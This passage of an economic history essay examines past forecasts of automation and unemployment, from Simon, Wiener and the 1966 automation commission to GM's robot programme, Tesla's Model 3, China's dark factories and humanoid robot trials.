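Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep an advantage in so many areas. But Simon was writing about comparative advantage, which people would keep even if machines did every job better. The rest of the passage therefore qualifies his forecast about employment much more than his forecast about technology.

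### Comparative advantage

A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if the worker gives up less of other work to do it than a machine would. The economist David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain why a country can gain from trade even if its partner produces everything more efficiently. Suppose a company has one machine and one worker, and each can do either of two tasks:

| | Invoices per hour | Repairs per hour |
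|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 2 |
| Worker | 5 | 1 |

The machine is faster than the worker at both processing invoices and making repairs. But a repair takes the machine half an hour, in which it could process 50 invoices, while the same repair takes the worker an hour, in which the worker could process only five. Say the company needs ten repairs, and the machine and the worker have ten hours each. If the machine makes the repairs, it has five hours left to process 500 invoices, and the worker processes another 50. If the worker makes the repairs, the machine can process 1,000 invoices, so the company gains from employing the worker.

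The example also shows why comparative advantage may not protect wages. If the machine costs $40 an hour to hire, a repair by machine costs $20, so the company will pay the worker up to $20 an hour. If the machine's price falls to $4 an hour, the company will pay the worker no more than $2. The worker still has a comparative advantage in repairs, because the machine and the worker each do both tasks as fast as before.

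Cheaper machines would also lower the price of some things the worker buys, but $2 an hour is not enough to live on unless food and housing become cheaper too. Comparative advantage supports wages only while machine time is scarce enough that using a machine for repairs means giving up something valuable. If companies can cheaply build more machines that can do every task, pay cannot rise above the cost of having a machine do the same work.

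Something similar happened to horses. Once tractors and lorries were cheap enough, feeding a horse cost more than its work was worth on most farms, even if the horse was still better at some jobs. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

Simon expected the average family income to reach $28,000, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century, as the blog A Technology Job Is No Excuse recounts in *Automation Anxiety* (2013). The economist Robert Heilbroner objected that incomes growing at 3 per cent a year would reach $224,000 within a century, and he thought people would stop wanting more goods long before then. The mean American family income in 2000 was about $66,000, or only about $12,000 in 1966 prices, so incomes grew too slowly to test Heilbroner's objection.

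### The jobs of 1980

Simon's technical forecast failed. In 1980 machines still could not do all the work that people could, and no machine could clean a hotel room, repair a roof or look after a child at any price. Most workers did not need comparative advantage to keep their jobs, because no machine could do the work.

Simon's forecast about occupations did better. Between 1960 and 1980, the share of American workers who operated factory machines and vehicles fell from 18 to 14 per cent. The share of service workers rose from 12 to 13 per cent, and that of professional and technical workers from 11 to 16. The share of skilled craft workers, including the mechanics who maintain machines, stayed at 13 per cent. These changes mostly fit Simon's forecast, but he gave no percentages in his summary, so they can confirm only its direction.

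In 1959 RAND listed repetitive clerical tasks among those that automation was reaching, but clerical workers rose from 15 per cent of the workforce in 1960 to 19 per cent in 1980. Computers made each record cheaper, but companies kept many more records, and people had to type the information in. Computers replaced clerks later, job by job. *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* gives the example of MIT's switchboard, where software prompts callers for a name, finds it in the directory and dials the extension.

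Managers made up 11 per cent of the workforce in both years, so companies had not handed management over to machines. However, *Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, a comment in the journal *Management Science*, answers yes if automation means systems planning, buying the latest machines, or using mathematics beyond simple arithmetic. Companies could do all three and still employ as many managers as before.

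### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old child. Researchers now use the term Moravec's paradox for the pattern that much of what people find difficult is easy for machines, while much of what people do without effort is hard for machines.

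Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while people have reasoned abstractly for perhaps a hundred thousand. Natural selection has had so long to improve sight and movement that people do not notice how much work their brains do to see and move. Moravec later estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. The VAX-11/780, a common research computer of the late 1970s, ran about a million. In 1979, Moravec's own robot, the Stanford Cart, took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs.

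Simon had seen part of this in 1960. He wrote that people kept their greatest comparative advantage in flexible problem-solving, in the flexible use of their senses and hands, and in using their legs on rough ground. His example of earth-moving equipment was a good one, because a building site keeps changing and piles of soil vary. In his *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) also noted that even the lowest species could live and reproduce without human instruction, which no computer could do.

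But Simon misjudged how hard these tasks were. He thought machines would be able to do them by 1980, but that people would keep the work because they were cheaper than machines. Moravec's explanation implies that machines could not do them at all without vastly more computing power. Simon also listed problem-solving alongside hands and legs, although computers were comparatively good at abstract reasoning.

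The paradox has exceptions. Checkers was easy for computers partly because it has exact rules, and the common sense needed to place a toy box in a playpen was hard although it involves no movement. Since 2012, neural networks have also become good at recognising objects in photographs, once a standard example of a hard task. Handling objects is still difficult, partly because the internet has billions of pages of text but very few records of how hard a hand presses when it picks something up.

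### The Triple Revolution

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American writers, academics and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum saying that the crisis in employment had already begun. Lee White, one of Johnson's lawyers, soon replied. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science writer Gerald Piel and the economist Robert Theobald prepared the memorandum.

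The signers of *The Triple Revolution* included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin, and Michael Harrington, a writer on poverty. Sources disagree about how many people signed. Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed* counts 32, while the archive of Pauling's papers lists the document as the work of Pauling and 34 others.

The three revolutions were in cybernation, nuclear weapons and human rights, and the committee wrote mostly about cybernation. It argued that computers and self-regulating machines together could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour, but that most people could buy those goods only if they had a job. As machines replaced workers, fewer people would have wages to spend, so companies would sell less and more workers would lose their jobs. Factories could then sit idle while families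 were poor.

Theobald (1964), in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, defended the idea that this was a new kind of change. He argued that a few people at computers could often control whole systems of linked machines, and that engineers were building the latest ones "practically to repair themselves". The second claim was a great exaggeration, as the steady share of craft workers up to 1980 suggests.

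The committee's main evidence was that output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the average since the war, and it expected still faster growth. It also reported that a durable machine could cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced. But three years is a short period for measuring productivity, and these three followed a recession. Productivity usually rises quickly in a recovery because companies can increase output before hiring many more people.

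Its figures on unemployment were more worrying. The official rate had so far stayed at or above 5.5 per cent in the 1960s, and was about 15 per cent for teenagers and 30 per cent for Black teenagers. The committee added people who had stopped looking for work or could find only part-time work, and estimated that more than 8 million wanted work, compared with 4 million in the official count. This was a fair criticism of the statistics, but it did not show that machines had caused the unemployment.

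The committee also claimed that of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962, private industry had created only about 200,000 through its own efforts. It expected no significant growth in private jobs in the coming years if computers spread through the service industries as well.

In *Confronting Automation*, the historian McGee describes an "automation panic" among the press and the public in the mid-1960s. Harrington (1965), in *Statues of Daedalus*, cited a Senate subcommittee that spoke of a "manpower revolution". Another signer, Ben Seligman, wrote in Commentary's *Automation and the State* that the United States had 20,000 computers by 1963. He cited a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that automation had eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959, but acknowledged that others disputed it.

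The committee proposed giving every individual and family "an adequate income as a matter of right", whether or not they worked. This would replace unemployment insurance and welfare payments and let people without jobs buy what the machines produced. During the transition, the committee also wanted the government to spend at least $2 billion a year on public works, help train 100,000 more teachers a year, and build up to a million low-cost homes a year. It estimated that each billion dollars of public works would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs.

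This large jobs programme had little point if, as the committee believed, machines were about to do nearly all the work. Theobald and another signer, James Boggs, similarly objected in a footnote that the proposals suited the old economy of scarcity better than the transition to abundance.

### The commission's reply

In August 1964 Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to examine the effects of technology on jobs. The New York Review of Books wrote that its task was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", and noted that only two of its fourteen members were economists. The members included Walter Reuther, the union leader whom Norbert Wiener had warned about automatic factories in 1949, and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson took no part in recommendations about computers because IBM sold them.

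In its February 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress accepted that productivity was growing faster than before the war. Output per hour in the private economy had risen by 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, compared with 2 per cent in the 35 years before. Much of the difference came from farming, without which the rate had risen only from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The commission concluded that this was rapid change but not a sharp break, and expected no such break in the next ten years.

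The commission also asked how quickly new inventions spread. One of its studies, by Frank Lynn, examined 20 major innovations and found that the typical time from technical discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after 1945. Edwin Mansfield examined 12 innovations in four industries and also found an average gap of about 14 years between invention and first use, but only a slight tendency for innovations to spread faster than before. The commission admitted that the samples were small. But if major inventions took more than a decade to reach the market, most of those that would affect jobs by 1975 had to exist already, and researchers could look for them.

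The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1966) updated an earlier survey of technology in 36 major industries. It also projected employment in 1975 from existing trends and the technical changes it could identify. The table compares its projection with what happened.

| Share of employment | 1964 | 1975, projected | 1975, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 44.2% | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| Blue-collar | 36.3% | 33.7% | 33.0% |
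| Service | 13.2% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Farm | 6.3% | 3.9% | 3.5% |

The projection was close, and much more accurate than the committee's expectation of a revolution. It was less accurate about total employment because it assumed 3 per cent unemployment. A recession pushed the rate to 8.5 per cent in 1975, and about 86 million people had jobs instead of the projected 88.7 million.

### Weak demand or clever machines

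The commission explained unemployment with arithmetic. If workers produce 2.8 per cent more each year, the same output needs about 2.8 per cent less labour. If the labour force also grows by 1.9 per cent a year, the additional workers need jobs too. A fall of about 0.4 per cent a year in average working hours offsets part of this. Output must therefore grow by about 2.8 + 1.9 − 0.4, or 4.3 per cent a year, to keep unemployment from rising. If people, companies and the government together do not buy that much more, unemployment rises.

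The commission found that this had happened in the 1950s. Output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year between 1953 and 1960. Given productivity growth in those years, another 0.4 percentage points of output growth a year would have kept unemployment steady. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 per cent a year, and the government cut taxes in 1964. By the end of 1965 unemployment had fallen from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent, although machines had kept improving.

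The committee and the commission agreed that demand was too low but disagreed about whether the government could raise it enough. The committee wrote that this had "proved impossible" in recent years, and that the underlying problem was machines gaining abilities faster than many people could. If that was right, extra demand should have helped mainly educated workers. In 1965, however, unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among people with eight years of schooling or less, and only from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent among college graduates.

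The commission compared the labour market to a queue. Employers hire the workers they find most attractive first, often using education as a rough guide even when the job does not require it. When demand is weak, people with little schooling stay at the back of the queue, and it can look as if technology has made them unemployable. When demand rises, employers hire further down the queue.

The committee also argued that military and space spending, then about a tenth of national output, was hiding the true level of unemployment. The Vietnam War soon pushed such spending up. But by 2000 military spending had fallen to about 3 per cent of output, and unemployment was only 4 per cent because other sources of demand had replaced it.

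The commission thought that displaced workers would need help. It wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and distinguished the general level of unemployment from the losses of particular people. An average of 3.9 million Americans were unemployed in 1964, but 14.1 million were out of work at some point that year. Employment in coal mining fell by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1954. The number of people working on farms fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, because productivity grew by 5.7 per cent a year and output by only 1.4 per cent. The commission wrote that many of those who left had exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto.

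The commission therefore recommended a public programme of 500,000 jobs, at an initial cost of about $2 billion, for people who could not find work elsewhere. It also urged Congress to study a minimum income allowance. The committee had wanted a guaranteed income because it believed jobs were disappearing, but the commission's reasons were that some people could not work and that the country had become rich enough to afford a minimum income. In 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed a limited version for families with children, which passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate.

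Some members were unhappy with the tone of the report. Reuther and several others thought it lacked urgency. Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty thought it paid too little attention to the benefits of technology.

### What happened to employment

Unemployment kept falling for the rest of the decade. Conversable Economist (2014) gives a rate of 3.8 per cent for February 1966, the month the commission reported. The commission had hoped for 3.5 per cent by the beginning of 1967, but the rate did not fall that far until April 1968. Strong demand also raised inflation, from under 2 per cent in 1965 to more than 5 per cent in 1969.

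By then, the predictions of mass unemployment looked foolish. Robinson, a reporter for the *Detroit Free Press*, recalled forecasts that unemployment would reach 10 per cent in 1965, when it averaged 4.5 per cent. In *Automation: The Retreating Catastrophe* (1966), the economist Yale Brozen mocked Wiener for predicting a decade of ruin that was at least 17 years late. Private employers added more than 9 million jobs between 1964 and 1969, although the committee had expected almost none.

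If machines had been replacing people as fast as the committee expected, output per hour should also have risen much faster than it did. Outside farming, it grew by nearly 3 per cent a year from the late 1940s to 1973, but by only about 1.4 per cent a year from 1973 to 1990. Growth picked up around 2000, as companies learned to use computers and the internet, but then slowed, and has averaged about 2 per cent a year since 2019.

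After the 1960s, American unemployment rose above 10 per cent in 1982 and 2020, and reached 10 per cent in 2009. A recession or a pandemic caused each rise, and the rate later fell. At the beginning of 2026 it was about 4.3 per cent.

Manufacturing employment, by contrast, peaked at about 19.6 million in June 1979, fell to about 11.5 million in early 2010 and was about 12.6 million in early 2026. Its share of all jobs outside farming dropped from more than a fifth to about 8 per cent. Machines were not the only cause. More than half of the fall in the number of jobs came after 2000, when Chinese imports grew rapidly and the United States went through two recessions. The National Academies had already warned that the economy of the 1980s was much more open to trade than that of the 1950s and 1960s.

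Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American regions between 1990 and 2007 and found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 per cent. Losing a job can reduce a worker's earnings for years. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied experienced workers in Pennsylvania who had lost their jobs in the early 1980s. Several years later, these workers were still earning about 25 per cent less than they would have been expected to earn had they kept their jobs, although the national unemployment rate had recovered.

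Computers also changed the kinds of jobs available. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2003 that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow steps a programmer can write down. Many of these tasks belonged to office and factory jobs that paid middling wages. Autor later calculated that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 per cent of American employment in 1979 to 46 per cent in 2012. Jobs grew at both ends of the pay scale, for managers and engineers as well as cleaners and security guards. Simon's list of the work left to people included unstructured problems and rough or face-to-face jobs, so it describes both ends fairly well. He did not predict that so much of this work would be badly paid.

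The committee was also partly right about people who leave the labour force. In 1964 about 97 per cent of American men aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work, and by 2025 about 89 per cent were. The unemployment rate does not count men who are neither working nor looking for work. Researchers disagree about how much of the decline comes from technology and how much from trade, ill health, disability benefits or prison records. Over the same period, so many women took jobs that the total labour force grew.

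### Language models and young workers

In the 1960s, people feared that machines would replace factory workers with little schooling. Language models are better at writing, programming and answering customers' questions than at moving boxes, so they have raised the same fear about office workers and graduates.

The strongest sign so far that AI is affecting employment is among people starting their careers. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published a study of payroll records from millions of American workers. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In an update in August 2026, the researchers put the gap for young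 workers at 19 per cent but found no widespread displacement.

Comparing jobs within the same company helps rule out the possibility that the companies hiring young programmers were doing badly. It does not rule out other causes that could have hurt beginners most, such as technology companies' unusually heavy hiring during the pandemic and the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared.

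Other studies found little effect. Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had in the early years of the internet. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average effects on earnings of more than a couple of per cent two years after ChatGPT's release.

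These findings can all be correct, because a company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. If young people in the most exposed jobs make up 1 per cent of the labour force, a 19 per cent fall in their employment would raise the national unemployment rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. That rise is too small to stand out from normal economic fluctuations, but nearly one in five of those young people would still have to find different work.

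## The fully automatic factory since the 1970s

Wiener gave no date for his factory without employees, but production engineers later supplied several. In the early 1970s their international research body, known by its French initials as CIRP, asked experts how manufacturing would develop. M. Eugene Merchant, who directed research planning at the American machine-tool maker Cincinnati Milacron, reported the answers. Writers often date the answers to his 1975 conference paper, but *Nel/mtira Technological Forecast for the Computer Control of Machine Tools* (Davies, Bruce and De Barr, 1975) lists a version from 1971.

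### The 1985 deadline

CIRP used a form of the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND had developed to combine expert opinions. Each expert answers a questionnaire anonymously, so nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and ask them to reconsider. After several rounds they report the median, the date with as many answers before it as after it. If nine experts answer 1978, 1980, 1982, 1984, 1985, 1988, 1990, 2000 and "never", the median is 1985, which does not show that one expert answered 2000 and another "never".

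The panel reached good agreement on 94 events, and 24 of them pointed to a computer-run automatic factory well before 2000. Baudin (2020), in *A 1975 Technology Forecast*, reprints the three that Merchant considered most important, with their median dates:

- By 1980, software for "full automation and optimization of all steps in the manufacturing of a part" would be in wide use.
- By 1985, full automation of complete plants under a central computer would "be a reality".
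- By 1990, more than half of the machine tools produced would belong to systems that moved parts between stations automatically under a central computer.

Baudin calls the method "subjective group-think". That is harsh, but a Delphi survey cannot show whether experts agree because of the evidence or because they have seen each other's answers. He also points out that small computers were already taking over factory control from large central ones.

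Merchant did not say how many plants would make full automation "a reality". The Hungarian researcher Hatvany (1980), in *Possible Consequences of the Intensive Computerization of Industrial Production and Management*, took the same survey to mean that full automation would not become general before the twenty-first century, although all its main components would exist by 2000. On that reading, a few working plants would have been enough to make it a reality in 1985. Hatvany, writing in 1978, also reported that industry could not yet buy programmable assembly machines, because the perception and decision-making they needed were still in AI laboratories, and that automatic inspection was rudimentary.

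A Japanese plan encouraged Merchant, who described it in a conference summary, Nevins and Merchant (1974). Under this plan, about ten people would run a machine-building factory that normally needed 700 to 800. Japan hoped to have a prototype by about 1980, at a cost of more than $100 million, roughly a third of it for software. According to Hatvany, the factory would make some 2,000 different components in batches of 25 or fewer and assemble them automatically. The Japanese government never built it on that scale, but paid for a smaller research project on flexible machining, which ended with a test plant in the early 1980s.

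In June 1978 Merchant repeated the dates in a trade magazine, according to Modern Machine Shop's *MMS Looks Back*, although the first deadline was only two years away. Manufacturers missed it, and Ayres (1989), in *Future Trends in Factory Automation*, found that the software for designing parts was still largely separate from the software for making them. Manufacturers also had not fully automated complete plants by 1985.

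The 1990 prediction is easier to check. Ayres cited a European estimate that 40 per cent of investment in numerically controlled machine tools went into linked systems, and concluded that the industry was ahead of a similar American forecast. But the estimate covered only numerically controlled machines, which made up just a third of machine tool purchases in the United States in 1983. If both figures applied to the same market, linked machines were about 13 per cent of the total. Even if every new machine had been numerically controlled, the share would have been 40 per cent, short of half.

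### Fanuc's night shift

A workshop that makes parts in small batches has a good reason to run its machines at night. According to American figures given by Ayres, machine tools in such shops spent only 6 per cent of the year cutting metal. The shops lost 44 per cent of the year because they did not fully use second and third shifts.

Fanuc, a Japanese maker of robots and machine controls, opened a plant near Mount Fuji around the beginning of 1981 that could machine parts overnight with nobody on the factory floor. Automatic carts carried metal parts to the machine tools. Visitors reported that about twenty people worked in the machining area by day and that one person watched from a control room at night. Assembly did not run unattended, and about sixty other people did that work by day.

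Even this took careful preparation. Ayres, drawing on the machining researchers Paul Wright and David Bourne, writes that the machines could not hold tolerances finer than 0.002 inches (about 0.05 millimetres). Staff supervised many runs of each program before leaving it to run overnight. They set cautious cutting speeds and avoided difficult shapes. They also fitted the tools, prepared the clamps and loaded the machines' magazines beforehand.

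Fanuc later claimed much longer unsupervised runs. In 2003 one of its executives told the magazine *Business 2.0* that robots at a Fanuc factory were building about 50 robots a day and could work on their own for up to 30 days. Fanuc designed these products itself, so its engineers could shape the parts to suit the robots. People still had to service the equipment between runs.

The American company Ingersoll Milling Machine attempted far more variety. It planned to make 25,000 different parts a year, 70 per cent of them one at a time. It spent $20 million on computer-integrated manufacturing, in which linked computers handle everything from the customer's order to cutting the metal. Just linking the company's records required replacing 1,300 programs, which took two years. Ayres doubted that the system had fully reached its goal after more than a decade of development.

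### General Motors buys robots

General Motors (GM) was the largest company to bet on the automatic factory. In 1980 it lost $763 million, only the second annual loss in its history. Armstrong and Shah recount in *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* that GM's chief executive, Roger Smith, returned from visiting a Toyota factory convinced that the company had to automate. Assembly Magazine reports that GM had 302 robots in 1980 and wanted 14,000 by the end of the decade.

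Accounts of the programme often put its cost at about $45 billion. The Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* states that most of this went on factory automation, but it also quotes GM's finance chief as saying that the company had spent $45 billion on its whole car business since 1980. The figure is so broad that it is a poor measure of what GM spent on robots.

The showpiece was the Detroit-Hamtramck assembly plant, which opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 driverless carts. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* cites the analyst Maryann Keller, who saw robots spray-paint each other instead of the cars. Lines stopped for hours while technicians corrected the software. Computers sent the wrong instructions, and cars received body parts meant for other cars. The University of Texas' *Results* reports that the monitoring equipment helped little because it produced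 more data than the workers had time to read.

GM came closer to removing production workers at Saginaw, Michigan, where in 1982 it had announced a "factory of the future" with 4,000 robots. Its Vanguard plant there made axles, a much simpler product than a car. When Kochan (1988) described the plant in *'Learning laboratory' aims to perfect automation concepts*, the machining area was working, but engineers had barely begun to commission the assembly area and had not yet built the automatic system for gathering the parts for each axle. The plant had $52 million of equipment and still needed 42 workers over two shifts, according to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*.

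In 1986 GM made 11.7 cars per employee, compared with 16.1 at Ford and 57.7 at Toyota. The comparison with Toyota exaggerates the gap, because GM made more than two-thirds of its own parts while Toyota bought more from suppliers, whose workers are not counted in its total. But two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who studied productivity over several decades, found that GM's plants fell further behind between 1984 and 1991.

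Robert Lutz, a senior car executive, blamed GM's accounting. GM counted the saving when it removed an assembly worker, but gave too little weight to the cost of the machines and the higher-paid technicians who maintained them. A plant automated this way could pay for itself only by running almost constantly.

GM had a useful comparison in the factory it shared with Toyota in Fremont, California. The University of Texas' *Failure Reasons* explains that Toyota's managers organised workers there into teams and let them stop the line when they saw a problem. They did not fill the plant with new technology. Hamtramck improved after its managers removed equipment that did not work and asked employees for advice. Its productivity rose by 65 per cent between 1986 and 1991. Designers also made the cars easier to build, reducing the number of fasteners in the Cadillac Seville's bumper system from 217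 in the 1990 model to 34 in the 1992 model.

### Why long lines stop

Some of GM's trouble came from connecting so many machines. Suppose a line has 50 stations in a row, with no storage between them, and each is available 99 per cent of the time. The line runs only when all 50 are working, which happens about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰) if they break down independently. Raising each station's availability to 99.9 per cent raises the line's to about 95 per cent and increases output by more than half.

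These percentages assume that someone repairs the broken station. Gordon reports in *Computers and Business* that robots in 1983 ran for about 1,000 hours between failures, and predicts 5,000 hours by 2000. A robot that fails every 1,000 hours and takes an hour to repair is available 99.9 per cent of the time, but a line of 50 such robots has a failure about every 20 hours. Each failure stops the line for an hour if a technician is on duty, but if the building is empty, the line stays stopped until someone arrives to repair it.

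The chance of running without any failure therefore matters more for an unattended factory. If failures come at random, this line has about a 30 per cent chance of running for 24 hours without one and almost no chance of doing so for 30 days. With Gordon's 5,000-hour robots, the chances are about 79 per cent for 24 hours and less than one in a thousand for 30 days.

Engineers can protect a line against breakdowns by storing parts between groups of stations. Ayres recommends keeping each store about half full. Suppose a store has room for 60 parts and the line makes one a minute. When a machine before the store breaks down, the later stations can use the 30 parts in it. When a machine after the store breaks down, the earlier stations can fill the 30 empty places. Either way, most of the line keeps working for half an hour. Engineers can also put several machines side by side to do the same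 job, so that one failure does not stop the others. Both methods cost money and take up space, especially if the product is as large as a car body.

### Tesla's Model 3

In 2010 Tesla took over the Fremont factory that GM and Toyota had shared. For the Model 3, Tesla's first mass-market car, chief executive Elon Musk wanted a factory so automated that he compared it to an alien warship. Tesla planned to make 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017, but made 2,425 in the last three months of that year.

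Problems with automation caused much of the delay, including at Tesla's battery plant in Nevada. At Fremont, the company removed a complicated network of conveyors meant to deliver parts to the line. One robot was supposed to place fibreglass mats on battery packs, but it kept failing to grip them. Musk said human hands were far better at picking up "fluff". Tesla then found that the cars did not need the mats.

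In April 2018 Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake", that the mistake was his, and that "humans are underrated". Tesla reached 5,000 cars in the last week of June, partly by building another assembly line in a large tent, where people did more of the work. It still used robots for jobs such as welding car bodies. The factory never ran without production workers, and about 10,000 people worked there at the time.

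### Loose parts, soft parts and new models

A welding robot can repeat one movement thousands of times because clamps hold the metal in the same place. Small differences between parts matter more in final assembly. According to Gordon's figures, an electric robot of 1983 could return to within about 0.13 millimetres of a position. If a pin has only 0.05 millimetres of clearance in its hole, that robot may miss even when the parts are perfect. A person feels the pin catch and shifts it slightly. In 1974, J. L. Nevins was already working at the Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts on assembly machines that measured such contact forces.

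Soft materials are harder for robots to handle because they change shape when touched. A car's wiring harness is a bundle of cables with many branches. If a robot lifts one connector, the others swing or tangle, so the robot cannot rely on stored positions for them. Carpets, hoses and rubber seals cause similar problems, and people still install most of them.

With each new product, people also have to do work that the factory had already automated. Ayres reports that when a machine starts making a new part, each of the sixth to fifteenth copies typically has a 20 per cent chance of being out of tolerance. A skilled machinist finds out whether the program, tool or clamp is at fault. Experience with one tool may not apply exactly to the next, since one tool can last four times as long as another from the same batch.

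Machinists notice trouble by the sound of the cutter, the colour of the metal chips and the smell of hot oil. Wright and Bourne expected that by 2010 unattended machines could diagnose errors and recover from them, but Ayres thought this might be too optimistic. He argued that machines were unlikely to replace skilled machinists before computers could beat the best chess players. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but machinists still set up machines and step in when they fail, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

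### China's dark factories

A "dark factory" can run with the lights off because nobody has to work on the production floor. The term became common in China, although Fanuc had used the idea decades earlier. In 2015 Changying Precision Technology, which makes phone parts in Dongguan, said that robots had let it cut a workforce from 650 to 60. Three people checked each production line, and others watched the control system. The company also said that its defect rate had fallen to less than 5 per cent, but the earlier rate, more than 25 per cent, was so high that it was easy to improve on.

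In July 2024 the phone maker Xiaomi announced a factory in Beijing that could run around the clock and make 10 million phones a year, or about one every three seconds. This is the company's figure for capacity, and it does not show how many phones the factory has made without a technician stepping in. Phones are also easier to automate than cars, because most of their parts are small and rigid and a factory can make millions of the same model.

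Car plants have some dark areas but are not entirely dark. When a *New York Times* reporter visited the carmaker Zeekr's plant in Ningbo in 2025, it had 820 robots, up from 500 when it opened four years earlier. Robots did nearly all of the welding and much of the transport, but people still did much of the final assembly and inspection.

### Counting robots

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, reported in September 2025 that factories had installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54 per cent of them in China. About 4.7 million industrial robots were in use worldwide. These figures do not measure how many hours a factory runs without people.

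According to the federation, the world average in 2023 was 162 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one robot for every 62 employees. South Korea had the highest density, at 1,012 per 10,000, but even there employees outnumbered robots by about ten to one.

Robot numbers have grown more slowly than some forecasters assumed. In a scenario from the mid-1980s, Gordon assumed that the number of robots in the United States would rise from about 5,000 to 500,000 by 2000. The actual number was about 90,000 in 2000 and about 380,000 in 2023. Ayres expected direct manufacturing labour to become insignificant before the second or third decade of this century, but in early 2026 most employees of American manufacturers were still production workers.

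GM has added robots again at Hamtramck, which it now calls Factory Zero. Weber (2026), in *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City*, reports that GM installed more than 50 Fanuc collaborative robots, which can work close to people, to attach components to electric vehicles. The United Auto Workers objected because the plant had recently laid off more than 1,000 workers. Sales of electric vehicles had also been weak, so the layoffs are not clear evidence that robots replaced those workers. GM is also testing an AI system that inspects every weld on every body. Previously, people checked four parts per shift. GM says the system helps workers find faults early, but workers still have to deal with those faults.

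### Learned control and humanoid robots

Since about 2023, robot makers have tried to deal with varied parts by training neural networks to control the robots. The network takes in camera images, and often a written instruction, and produces the next movements instead of repeating stored positions. Developers train it mainly on recordings of people operating robots, so it can adjust when an object is not exactly where it was before.

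In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that its π\*0.6 model had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry for more than two hours without interruption. The model had also practised on the robots and learned from its mistakes, which more than doubled its hourly output and roughly halved its failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. The company ran these tests itself, but they covered two of the main difficulties, handling soft objects and working for hours. The results still fall well short of the reliability that a long assembly line needs.

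Humanoid robots have attracted the most attention because, in principle, they can use workplaces designed for people. The best-documented factory trial was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where robots from the American company Figure placed sheet-metal parts in a welding fixture. Figure reported in November 2025 that the robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 running hours during a deployment of about 11 months. That is roughly 72 parts an hour. The company also said the robots had contributed to more than 30,000 cars, but they did only one small step in making each one.

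Figure said that its robots worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays, so 1,250 hours is about 25 weeks of work. It also said that the forearm was the part that failed most often. In April 2025 *Fortune* reported that only one robot was doing the job at a time, in an article that Figure's founder disputed. Loading a fixture is useful work, but the metal parts were rigid and the task hardly changed.

Tesla has made larger promises for its own humanoid, Optimus. In January 2025 Musk expected several thousand of the robots to be doing useful work by the end of the year. In January 2026 he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla was not using it in its factories "in a material way". Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, plans to use the humanoid Atlas to sort parts at its plant in Georgia from 2028 and to assemble components from 2030.

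In a rare estimate of productivity, an executive at the Chinese manufacturer UBTech told the *Financial Times* in early 2026 that its Walker S2 robot was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. A robot half as productive as a person could do an eight-hour shift's work in sixteen hours, and might be worth buying if it were cheap enough. But if someone has to stand nearby to restart it, the factory must still pay that person for both shifts.

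## Which predictions came true, how late, and why

The table compares the main predictions. A plus sign marks a prediction that had not come true by 2026, so its delay factor is a minimum.

| Forecaster and prediction | Made | Deadline | State at the deadline | Fulfilled | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener: mass unemployment from automatic factories | 1949 | 1959–69 | US unemployment about 3.5% | No | 3.8+ |
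| Turing: a program fools 30% of interrogators for five minutes | 1950 | About 2000 | Chatbots easy to detect | 2025 | 1.5 |
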